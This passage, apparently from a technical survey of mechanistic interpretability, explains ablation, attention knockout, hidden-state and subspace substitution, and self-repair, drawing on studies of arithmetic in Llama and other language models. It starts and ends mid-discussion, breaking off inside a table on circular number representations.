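Knockout therefore removes the contribution of "6" and makes those of "+" and "8" two and a half times as large. If the answer changes, either effect could be the reason. Setting the value vector of "6" to zero avoids the second effect, but makes the head's output smaller than usual.

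*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared blocking attention to the start-of-input marker with setting the marker's value to zero, in a model that controls a robot. Blocking attention disturbed the attention output more but changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting states, so the size of the immediate disturbance was a poor guide to the final effect.

Blocking an attention edge can also affect unblocked edges. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) stopped the tokens around an entity's name from attending to that name. Later positions then also attended to the name less, although their own attention to it was not blocked. A drop in performance after a knockout therefore does not necessarily mean that the answer travelled along the blocked edge.

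### The All-for-One experiments

Mamidanna and colleagues combined averaging with blocked attention to find out how little communication between tokens a model needs for mental arithmetic. Their main model was Llama 3 8B and their main task was adding three numbers, A+B+C. They divided the network into three stages:

1. Wait: in the first layers, no position receives information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt.
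2. Transfer: in the next few layers, the last position can attend to all the others, while every other position attends only to itself.
3. Compute: in the remaining layers, the last position also attends only to itself.

The second and third stages use a method called attention-based peeking. It lists the positions that each token may attend to and sets all other attention scores to minus infinity. Every token may always attend to the marker at the start of the text.

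For the waiting stage they developed context-aware mean ablation (CAMA). It replaces the hidden state at position t after the waiting layers with an average:

x̃(t) = E[ m(x′, t, L) ], over prompts x′ with x′(t) = x(t)

Here L is the number of waiting layers, and m(x′, t, L) is the hidden state at position t after those layers when the model reads prompt x′. To compute the average for the 20 in "42+20+15", the researchers run prompts of the same form with 20 in second place and random numbers in first place. The third number doesn't matter because no position receives information from later ones. The averaged hidden state can still represent 20 as the second number in a sum, but it contains no information about the 42.

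They measured faithfulness as the accuracy of the stripped-down network on prompts that the full model answers correctly. On A+B+C, faithfulness stayed high when layers 0 to 14 waited and collapsed when layer 15 waited too. Two transfer layers, 15 and 16, were enough. The same settings worked well on most other problems:

| Problem | Accuracy of full Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 99.4% | 0.995 |
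| A+B−C | 93.2% | 0.944 |
| A−B−C | 74.8% | 0.995 |
| A−B+C | 29.6% | 0.312 |
| A+B | 96.2% | 0.854 |
| A−B | 89.9% | 0.987 |
| A×B | 93.7% | 0.710 |
| A÷B | 96.6% | 0.887 |

The low score on A−B+C may not be good evidence about the method, because the full model itself fails most of these problems. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, solves 97.7% of them, and its faithfulness is 0.967. Multiplication is a clearer exception, with a faithfulness of only 0.503 in Llama 3.1. Two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, could wait for only about 11 layers and needed more transfer layers than Llama. At the settings the researchers chose for them, with nine waiting layers followed by seven or eight transfer layers, faithfulness on A+B was just 0.620 and 0.647. The two-layer transfer is therefore a finding about the Llama models.

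A model could solve 42+20+15 by computing 62 at the position of the 20 and sending that partial sum onwards. The stripped-down network can't do this, because the position of the 20 has no information about the 42 during the waiting period and can't attend to the 42 afterwards. Llama 3 8B can evidently manage without partial sums at earlier positions, although the intact model might still compute some. The result fits Stolfo and colleagues' earlier account, in which attention brings the operands to the last position and MLPs there compute the answer.

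*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* found nearly the same boundary with a cruder method. It set the entire attention output to zero, at every position, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Accuracy on three-digit sums was about 0% when the ablation began at layer 17 and at least 99.9% when it began at layer 18. The paper counts layers from 1, so its layer 17 is Mamidanna and colleagues' layer 16, the second of their transfer layers. Its text and table differ by one layer, so the two papers' results agree to within one layer.

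A stripped-down network might use a route that normally matters little, so these results don't prove that the full model depends on layers 15 and 16. Mamidanna and colleagues tested this separately by running the full model and, in one layer at a time, blocking the last position from attending to anything but itself and the start marker. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two.

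Layer 13 also mattered for A−B−C and A−B+C. This is puzzling because layer 13 is only a waiting layer in the stripped-down network, which still scores 0.995 on A−B−C. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which may arise because the two methods remove information differently. Blocking attention in layer 13 forces more weight onto the last position and the marker, whereas CAMA supplies a hidden state typical of such problems.

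Few of the heads in the two transfer layers are needed for high accuracy. Each layer has 32 heads, and the researchers removed them one at a time, each time choosing the head whose removal harmed performance least. On A+B+C, accuracy was still 95.5% after they had removed 59 of the 64. Three of the remaining five attended to the operands: head 21 in layer 16 to the first, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. Accuracy was 64.5% with only these three left and fell to 8.5% when head 13 was also removed.

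Repeating the search in the full model left the same five heads, and accuracy with those five was 98.8%. The correct answer also became readable at about layer 24 in both networks. This is good evidence that the stripped-down network uses the model's normal mechanism.

### What a failed ablation means

The long waiting stage appeared only with CAMA. Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four other ways of making tokens wait:

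- copying each token's starting vector directly to the end of the waiting layers
- averaging hidden states over prompts made of random tokens, instead of over other arithmetic problems
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker in every waiting layer
- running each token through the waiting layers by itself, with only the start marker before it

All four gave a faithfulness of zero. A researcher who had tried only the third might have concluded that the numbers in a sum must exchange information from the first layers on, but CAMA's success rules that out. An ablation may therefore fail because of how it was done rather than because of the mechanism it was meant to test.

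CAMA computes its averages with ordinary attention in the early layers, so the hidden states still reflect that the prompt is an arithmetic problem. The four alternatives remove or scramble that context. Their failures suggest that early attention is needed to provide it, and that only the computation that depends on the other numbers can wait until later layers.

Mamidanna and colleagues report that blocking attention to the start marker was "devastating to model performance", even though the marker comes before the numbers and so cannot contain any information about them. Large language models give the first position a great deal of attention, a pattern called an attention sink. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that about 94% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give this position an attention weight above 0.3.

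The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output never mixes in other tokens. Early MLPs amplify this signal into a very large vector that points in almost the same direction for every text. A head whose output isn't needed can then put its attention weight on the first position. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) offers a related explanation, that this attention sink keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

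Blocking attention to the marker turns such heads back on. If a token gives the marker a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1, blocking the marker raises the token's weight on itself to 1, and the head adds ten times as much of that token's value as before. A token that can attend only to itself is also in the same situation as the first token of a text. In Llama 2, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and that token became a new sink. Without the exception for the marker, attention-based peeking would put nearly every token in this situation.

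The zeroing experiment in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* supports this reading. It removed everything the late-layer heads added, including the marker's contribution, and the sums remained correct. Blocking the marker therefore probably does harm by shifting attention to other tokens. Deleting the marker from the prompt is a different intervention because the next token moves into first place. According to Peng and colleagues, that token becomes the sink within two layers in Llama 3 models.

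The same caution applies to the prompts on which the stripped-down network failed. It did well when words replaced the symbols, with a faithfulness of 1.000 on "The sum of A and B is". But on "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", faithfulness was 0.005, although the full model got 99.8% of these problems right. On a Python program that assigns two numbers to variables and prints their sum, faithfulness was 0.001, while the full model's accuracy was 99.9%. Faithfulness was 0.020 on the subtraction versions of both prompts.

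Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that such prompts need further components to understand language or code. That is plausible. In the Python program, for example, the "a" inside the print command may have to get its value from the line that assigns it, but the stripped-down network blocks attention between earlier positions. However, the team ran these prompts with the layer settings they had found for A+B+C, so the failure shows only that those settings are not enough here. The model may still use the same operand heads when a sum comes in a story.

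### Self-repair

Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation, a phenomenon known as self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it by comparing what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text in several families of models, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes improved the model's prediction.

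Some of this happens without any other head or MLP changing its output. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final hidden state by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLPs work in parallel, the change in the logit is

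Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. With a logit of 15, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so rescaling has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation can make it especially strong. For one head in Pythia 160M, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping.

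When some heads are removed, others can compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing three heads that help the model answer "Mary" reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57 logits. When the researchers kept the normalisation factor fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling cannot be the main cause.

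In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair comes from components that were already active. The usual interpretation is that backups switch on when the main heads fail. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

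They then set the core to various strengths instead of simply deleting it. If its activation is a on the current statement and a′ on the partner statement, setting it to v corresponds to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of +1 is the normal state, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core the activation it has on the partner statement. As the dose changed, the contribution E of a typical later component followed a straight line:

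E(λ) = own + γλ

Components with a negative slope γ are counterweights, which pull against the core's signal. Take a counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −1, and a core neuron whose activation is 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner:

| What happens to the core | Activation | Dose | Counterweight's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Mean ablation (average of 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
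| Zero ablation | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Resampling from the false partner | −1 | −1 | +1 |

After mean ablation, the counterweight no longer opposes the verdict, which reduces the effect of losing the core. After zero ablation, it supports the verdict and so looks like a backup. In both cases, its response still follows the same straight line as before. The apparent amount of repair depends on the dose, which the researcher doesn't choose in an ordinary ablation. When a core neuron responds almost equally to both statements, Δ is small and even mean ablation can deliver a large dose. The largest in these experiments was 5.1, far outside the range in which the straight line holds.

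Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well. On the GPT-2 task with Mary and John, seven of the ten later heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, which earlier work had identified as suppressing the name the model is about to predict, had by far the steepest slope.

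If this account is right, ablation understates the importance of the core, but the compensation is not evidence that the model reorganises itself after damage. Researchers could look for components that counteract the core in the intact model, and test a component at several strengths instead of deleting it once. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed might come from differences in ablation strength between prompts.

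The reanalysis does not settle the matter. Its main experiments cover a single true-or-false task, and its authors say that a component could be idle in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Gong and colleagues' backups don't clearly fit that description, since they already contributed 0.57 before the main heads were removed. The two studies also removed different sets of heads and measured contributions differently, so their numbers are hard to compare.

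None of these self-repair experiments involved arithmetic, but in the test of Llama 3 8B, other layers may have compensated on the two tasks where blocking layer 16 did little harm. Compensation cannot explain the large drop after blocking layer 15, because it would have made that drop smaller.

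## Hidden-state substitution

Hidden-state substitution replaces the entire hidden state at a token position, whereas patching one MLP output replaces only one term of the sum that makes up that state. To substitute the state at "=" after layer 20, a researcher stores h(20) from the source run "2+3=" and writes it over h(20) in the target run "6+8=". The token's starting vector and every attention and MLP output from the first 20 layers at that position then come from the source run.

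The hidden states at "6", "+" and "8" remain those of the target run, so heads in the higher layers can still move the 6 and the 8 to the last position, "=". The outcome depends on what the model has already moved there by layer 20 and what it moves later. A substitution is also less specific than a patch, because a changed answer doesn't show whether the state carried an operand, the result, the operation, or only a prediction that a short number comes next.

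### One operand becomes 9999

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, substituted whole states in Mistral-7B, which processes numbers digit by digit. The prompts asked for the sum of two four-digit numbers, a task the model usually gets right. In the source run the first number was 9999. With o as the target run's normal answer, o′ as the source run's answer and o* as the answer after substituting the state at layer i and position t, they measured the effect as

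E(i,t) = |o* − o| / |o′ − o|

A score of 0 means the answer did not change, and a score of 1 means it moved by the full distance between the original answer and the source answer.

Before about layer 14, substituting states at the digits of the first number changed the answer a lot, while substituting the state at the last position barely changed it. After about layer 20, the pattern reversed. This agrees with Stolfo and colleagues' account of GPT-J.

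On one example, 5678 + 1234, they also substituted the digits one at a time at layer 8. The last column applies their formula to the published answers:

| Digit substituted | Model's answer | Equivalent sum | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 | 0 |
| 5 → 9 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 | 0.93 |
| 6 → 9 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 | 0.07 |
| 7 → 9 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 | 0.005 |
| 8 → 9 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 | 0.0002 |
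| All four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 | 1 |

The scores range from 0.93 to 0.0002 even though every substitution worked perfectly, because the formula weights each digit by its place value. The formula also ignores direction, so a disrupted model that outputs an unrelated large number can score highly. Zhu and colleagues say they intend the measure for qualitative use only.

In longer numbers, a probe at each digit could read the value of the number up to that point, so the state at the final 9 of 9999 probably contains the whole number. But substituting that state changed only the units digit of the answer. Probes could also read both operands at later words in the prompt, where substitution had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model stores the numbers at those positions without using them. However, if the model can use either the original number or a later copy, replacing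 only the copy would also have little effect.

Another experiment shifted the last position's hidden state in six consecutive layers, along the direction a probe uses to read the answer. When the shift was applied in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer to 73% of 1,000 questions. Any increase counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515, which no hypothesis about the mechanism had predicted.

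### Predicting the exact answer

In an interchange intervention, the researcher first writes down a causal model, a small diagram of the quantities the network might compute and how they depend on each other. For addition, it can be as simple as answer = a + b. She then specifies where the network supposedly holds one of these quantities, substitutes the hidden state there, and uses the causal model to predict what the answer should become.

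With the source "2+3=" and the target "6+8=", each hypothesis about a substituted state predicts a different number:

| What later layers take from the substituted state | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The first operand | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| The second operand | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Both operands, or their sum | 5 |
| Nothing that differs between the prompts | 14 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the number predicted by the hypothesis. If that number is 10, and neither prompt leads to 10 on its own, an answer of 10 is strong evidence for the hypothesis because a merely disrupted model would rarely produce it. The same method can be applied to other tasks, such as testing whether the hidden states of list items encode a running count.

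An answer of 5 doesn't show whether the state at "=" contains the 2 and the 3 separately, for a later MLP to add, or already contains the 5. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to replace one operand inside the state and leave the other unchanged.

### Replacing part of a state

A hidden state with 4,096 entries can hold several quantities along different directions. Let h_o be the state in the target run and h_c the state in the source run. The columns of the matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length one, which span the subspace to be replaced. The new state is

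h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Rᵀh gives the coordinates of a state h within the subspace. The formula replaces the target's coordinates with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. If k equals the full length of the state, this replaces the whole state.

Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, and the model stored the first operand along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6). The two states would be

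- target, "6+8=": h_o = 6·(0.6, 0.8) + 8·(−0.8, 0.6) = (−2.8, 9.6)
- source, "2+3=": h_c = 2·(0.6, 0.8) + 3·(−0.8, 0.6) = (−1.2, 3.4)

With R = (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ, the coordinates are Rᵀh_o = 6 and Rᵀh_c = 2. The new state is (−2.8, 9.6) + (2 − 6)·(0.6, 0.8) = (−5.2, 6.4), which is the state for operands 2 and 8. Copying only the first entry of h_c would give (−1.2, 9.6), which corresponds to operands of about 6.96 and 6.72. Each entry depends on both operands, so the researcher needs to find the direction that encodes the operand being replaced.

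Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns R from examples. The researcher chooses a layer, a position, the number of dimensions k and a causal model. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a source and a target prompt, and compute the answer that the causal model predicts.
2. Run the model on the target prompt with the substitution defined by the current R.
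3. Calculate the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the model gives the predicted answer a high probability.
4. Adjust R to reduce the loss, keeping its columns perpendicular and of length one.

The language model's parameters stay fixed during training. Interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs shows whether the subspace generalises.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied DAS to Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, the researchers took the subspace said to hold the starting month in "six months after October" and substituted its contents into "two months after April". If the subspace holds only the starting month, the model should answer December. They trained separate subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They tried up to 8 dimensions for months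 and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums, and the largest subspace usually worked best.

At the last position, just before the MLP of layer 18, hidden-state substitution could replace either input of the calendar and clock questions with more than 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while accuracy for the answer reached 100%. Ordinary sums followed the same pattern. The two inputs are therefore still separate before this MLP, and the answer is present after it.

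### Results that hold by construction

Some hidden-state substitutions succeed in any transformer that can add, regardless of how it adds. After the final layer, the next-token scores depend only on the hidden state at "=". Replacing that state with the one from "2+3=" therefore makes the model output 5. Substitutions in the last few layers are almost as certain to work, because little computation remains.

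The first layers have the opposite problem. In a model that adds no position information to its token vectors, the state at "6" before layer 1 is the vector from the lookup table. Replacing it with the vector for "2" is the same as typing a 2, so the model must answer 10. An interchange intervention accuracy of 100% at either end gives no information about the mechanism.

The informative results lie between these extremes. At some layer, replacing the state at the first operand stops changing the answer, because heads in earlier layers have already copied the 6 elsewhere. This shows by which layer the information has been copied, but the state may still contain the operand. If replacing the last position's state has no effect until a later layer, then in the layers between, the information must have been held at another position or split across several. The most useful place to substitute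 a state is one where the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither prompt would give, as in the experiments just before layer 18.

Researchers can choose source prompts to test whether a subspace holds only the first operand. If the original prompt is "6+8=", substituting the subspace's value from "6+3=" should leave the answer at 14, because the first operand is the same. A change to 9 would show that the subspace also carries the second operand. Substituting the value from "9+5=" should change the answer to 17, but if the subspace actually holds the sum, the answer should stay at 14. Replacing the state with a random vector of the same length tests whether any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

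### States from a written-out chain of thought

Models often solve word problems only if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested whether single hidden states from such a chain can help a model that must answer immediately. They used the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

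In the source run, the model reasoned step by step, and the researchers stored the hidden states of every token it wrote. In the target run, the model received the same question with an instruction to give only the final number. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the last position of this prompt with one stored state from the same layer, then let the model continue. This also moved the state to a different position, which is a separate complication in models with rotary embeddings. They repeated the procedure for every token of the reasoning chain and about half of the layers.

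| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written-out steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy with the answer only | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Questions solved by at least one substitution | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate, states at verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Success rate, states at operands | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Success rate, first quarter of the chain | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Success rate, last quarter of the chain | 22.0% | 23.2% |

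The figures above 99% are less impressive than they look because a typical question allowed more than 2,000 attempts and only one had to succeed. The success rates, which are more useful, were highest in the middle and late layers, peaking at layer 17 in Llama and at the final layer in Qwen. They were also higher for chains that ended in the right answer, but chains that ended in a wrong answer still contained some states that led to the right one.

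One chain, for instance, gave 145% of 200 as 29. Substituting its state at the word "find" from layer 13 made Llama write a new calculation and reach the correct total of 490. Mehrafarin and colleagues take such cases as evidence that hidden states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written chain fails.

Another explanation is that many of these states make the model more likely to reason step by step, and that it then solves the question afresh from the prompt. Llama's output after the substitution supports this. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full chain of steps despite the instruction, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a number, barely above the 8.7% without any substitution. With states from the last quarter of the chain, accuracy on number-only answers was somewhat higher, at 15.3%, so some of those states may contain the result itself.

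The timing is also consistent with this interpretation. Using the hidden state from the best single location in the first quarter of the chain, the model solved up to 80% of the questions if it had enough room to write, close to its normal accuracy with written-out steps. With a state from any single later location, it solved no more than 24%. Mehrafarin and colleagues describe the early states as carrying a reasoning-oriented signal that needs space to unfold.

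A control experiment replaced the states behind successful substitutions in Llama with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% of those substitutions still worked, so the content of the state matters. But a random vector neither contains the solution nor makes the model more likely to write out steps, so the control cannot distinguish between these two explanations. A state from the chain of thought for a different question would be a better test.

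In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the experiment to 25 reasoning tasks, using three late layers. On average, 17% of the states in Llama and 28% in Qwen led to the right answer. For each question, they averaged the successful states, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and turned the answer-only prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, above the 69% and 77% they reached with a full chain of thought.

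Finding these directions requires the correct answers, which the researchers used to sort the states into successful and unsuccessful ones. On a true-or-false question, such a direction might simply point towards "true". Averaging the directions over a task, which would remove what is specific to each question, brought no improvement. A first attempt to predict the direction from the prompt also failed. The experiment shows that most questions have a hidden state that leads to the right answer, but not that the model could reach it without help.

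### Patching along the chain

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested activations from a different question. They copied the outputs of attention heads rather than whole hidden states, so their method is a form of activation patching. They tested the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems. For every token of a written chain of thought, they copied each head's output into an answer-only run, at the position just after "The answer is".

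Patching single heads had little effect, so the researchers grouped the chain's tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all of them together. They measured how far the probabilities for the next token differed from those after a full chain, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Patching reduced the average difference from 0.39 to 0.24 with activations from the same problem and to 0.26 with activations from a different one.

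By this measure, most of the improvement did not depend on the particular problem. The correct token's lead over its strongest rival depended on it more. Patching from the same problem closed only 18% of the gap to the full chain, and patching from a different problem closed only 10%. This readout covers only the first token of the answer, so the model could not improve its score by writing out steps first.

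Dura and colleagues then set the chosen heads' outputs to zero while the model wrote its chain:

| Heads set to zero | Problems solved with a chain, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Heads chosen by patching from the same problem | 0 |
| Heads chosen at random | 12 |
| Heads chosen by their response to random activations | 4 |

The table uses the heads selected by the difference in probabilities. Removing them did more damage than removing random heads, which suggests that they are unusually important. But removing heads selected with meaningless activations was almost as damaging, so part of the effect may come from heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Many failures also involved losing the answer phrase or confusing the question with the worked example. With only 32 problems, this is weak evidence that the heads carry reasoning itself.

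### When a subspace substitution misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that when researchers search for a subspace that changes the answer, substituting its values can produce the predicted answer through a direction the model does not normally use for the task. Replacing a whole state does not carry this risk.

The example combines two perpendicular directions. Activity along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but no later component responds to it. The other direction is dormant, meaning that its activity is the same in both prompts, although changing it would change the answer. Replacing the activity along either direction alone has no effect, but replacing it along the direction halfway between them can change the answer.

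Let the first entry of a vector be the disconnected direction and the second the dormant one. The source activation is (4, 0), the target activation is (−4, 0), and the learned direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The coordinates along v are 4/√2 and −4/√2, so the substitution gives

(−4, 0) + (8/√2)·(1, 1)/√2 = (−4, 0) + (4, 4) = (0, 4)

The second entry of the activation was 0 in both runs, but the substitution has changed it to 4. Later layers respond to this value as if it carried information from the source prompt. Replacing the whole activation would instead give (4, 0), which changes only the first entry, so the answer would stay the same.

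Such pairs of directions are easy to find among the neurons of an MLP. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, but their combined output has only 4,096 entries, so at least 10,240 dimensions of neuron activity never reach the residual stream. In a task where a model has to identify a name in a sentence, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, even though earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They found similar cases in factual recall.

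They consider another interpretation, that the MLP represents the information twice, in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. The substitution would then disrupt a real cancellation instead of creating a false signal. They think this is unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP that lies between two components exchanging the information.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The objection to the definition is reasonable. A direction that the model really uses may also have a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part is not enough to dismiss the result.

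In an MLP, a researcher can remove the disconnected part of the learned direction and repeat the substitution to see whether the effect survives. In the example, this leaves only the dormant direction, which has the same value in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the model uses the learned direction, the remaining part still differs between the prompts and should still change the answer. A researcher can also compare substituting the subspace with substituting the whole component. If only the subspace transfers the answer, the result is suspect, although the whole component can also fail because its other contents cancel the effect.

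Makelov and colleagues argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to the problem than subspaces of MLP neurons. They also found a direction there that passed further tests of how the model writes and reads the information. Feucht and colleagues, also working in the residual stream, learned separate subspaces for sums and for months, then substituted states between the two tasks. They often obtained the answers expected if the tasks share a base-10 sum. DAS had not trained the subspaces to produce these answers, so an accidental pathway is a less likely explanation.

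## Competing accounts of how a model adds

Patching and ablation experiments both indicate that in mid-sized models, attention heads bring the operands of a small sum to the last position, where MLPs produce the answer. It is still unclear how those MLPs get 14 from 6 and 8. In one account, thousands of neurons each apply a narrow rule. In another, the model represents numbers as points on circles and adds them by adding angles. In a third, separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. Successful interventions support each account, so the three may partly describe the same mechanism.

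### Many neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons at the last position of Llama 3 8B, using sums, differences, products and quotients of numbers up to 300. Few neurons had a large effect. They measured faithfulness by how close the correct answer's logit was to the highest logit. The two stayed close when they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each middle and late layer (about 1.5%) and set the others to their average activations.

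Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of operands. One neuron in layer 24 was most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a remainder, a digit pattern or two equal operands. They call such rules heuristics and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

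Suppose three such neurons are active on "6+8=". One supports results from 10 to 19, another supports even results, and the third supports results that end in 4. Numbers such as 4, 12 and 24 get support from two of them, but only 14 gets support from all three. The model therefore gives the right answer, although no single rule determines it.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons automatically. For a rule that applied to k prompts, they took the k prompts on which a neuron contributed most and gave the neuron that rule's label if at least 60% of those prompts fitted the rule. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. When they set all neurons with a given label to zero, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. Accuracy fell further when they removed neurons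 from several of the rules that applied to a prompt. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The criteria for labelling a neuron are loose, since up to 40% of its strongest prompts can fail to fit its rule, and it can match any of a long list of ranges, remainders and patterns. The account also leaves part of the arithmetic unexplained, because it does not cover how a neuron's inputs produce the behaviour its rule describes. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the result ends in 4 must respond to 6+8 and 7+7 but not to 6+9.

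The account also does not predict which wrong number a model will give. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. However, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on these prompts.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems. They build on earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Du and colleagues on manipulating arithmetic neurons. They summarize that work as showing that ablating such neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact.

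Naganna and colleagues ranked the late-layer neurons of Llama 3 8B by their effect on the answer in each of three problem formats. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed run. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

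The experiment doesn't establish Naganna and colleagues' conclusion that these failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of different circuits. Both runs had the same operands, so late neurons in the successful run may already carry the right answer. Copying them would then supply that answer whatever had gone wrong earlier in the failed run, even if it had lost an operand on the way to the last position. The result does show that the same late neurons can produce the answer in all three formats. This is consistent with the failure of Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down network on stories and code, if those formats need a different route to the same neurons.

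The neurons' labels were less stable than their membership in the circuit. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, compared with only 20–25% for the other operations. Partial agreement for addition was much higher, with the sets of rule types in two formats overlapping by 83% on average (types in both sets as a share of types in either). Still, if a neuron's label changes with the wording of a problem, it is hard to describe that neuron as applying one fixed rule.

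### Numbers as points on circles

On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° · n/T. Numbers that differ by T are at the same point, so a circle with period 2 records only whether a number is odd or even, and a circle with period 10 records its last digit. A model that stores numbers this way can add them by adding their angles. For 6+8, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
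|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, … |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |

To turn these angles into an answer, the model can give each candidate n a score that is highest when all its angles match:

score(n) = Σ cos(360° · (n − 14)/T), summed over the periods T

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Total | Total with period 100 added |
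|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.81 |
| 9 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.05 |
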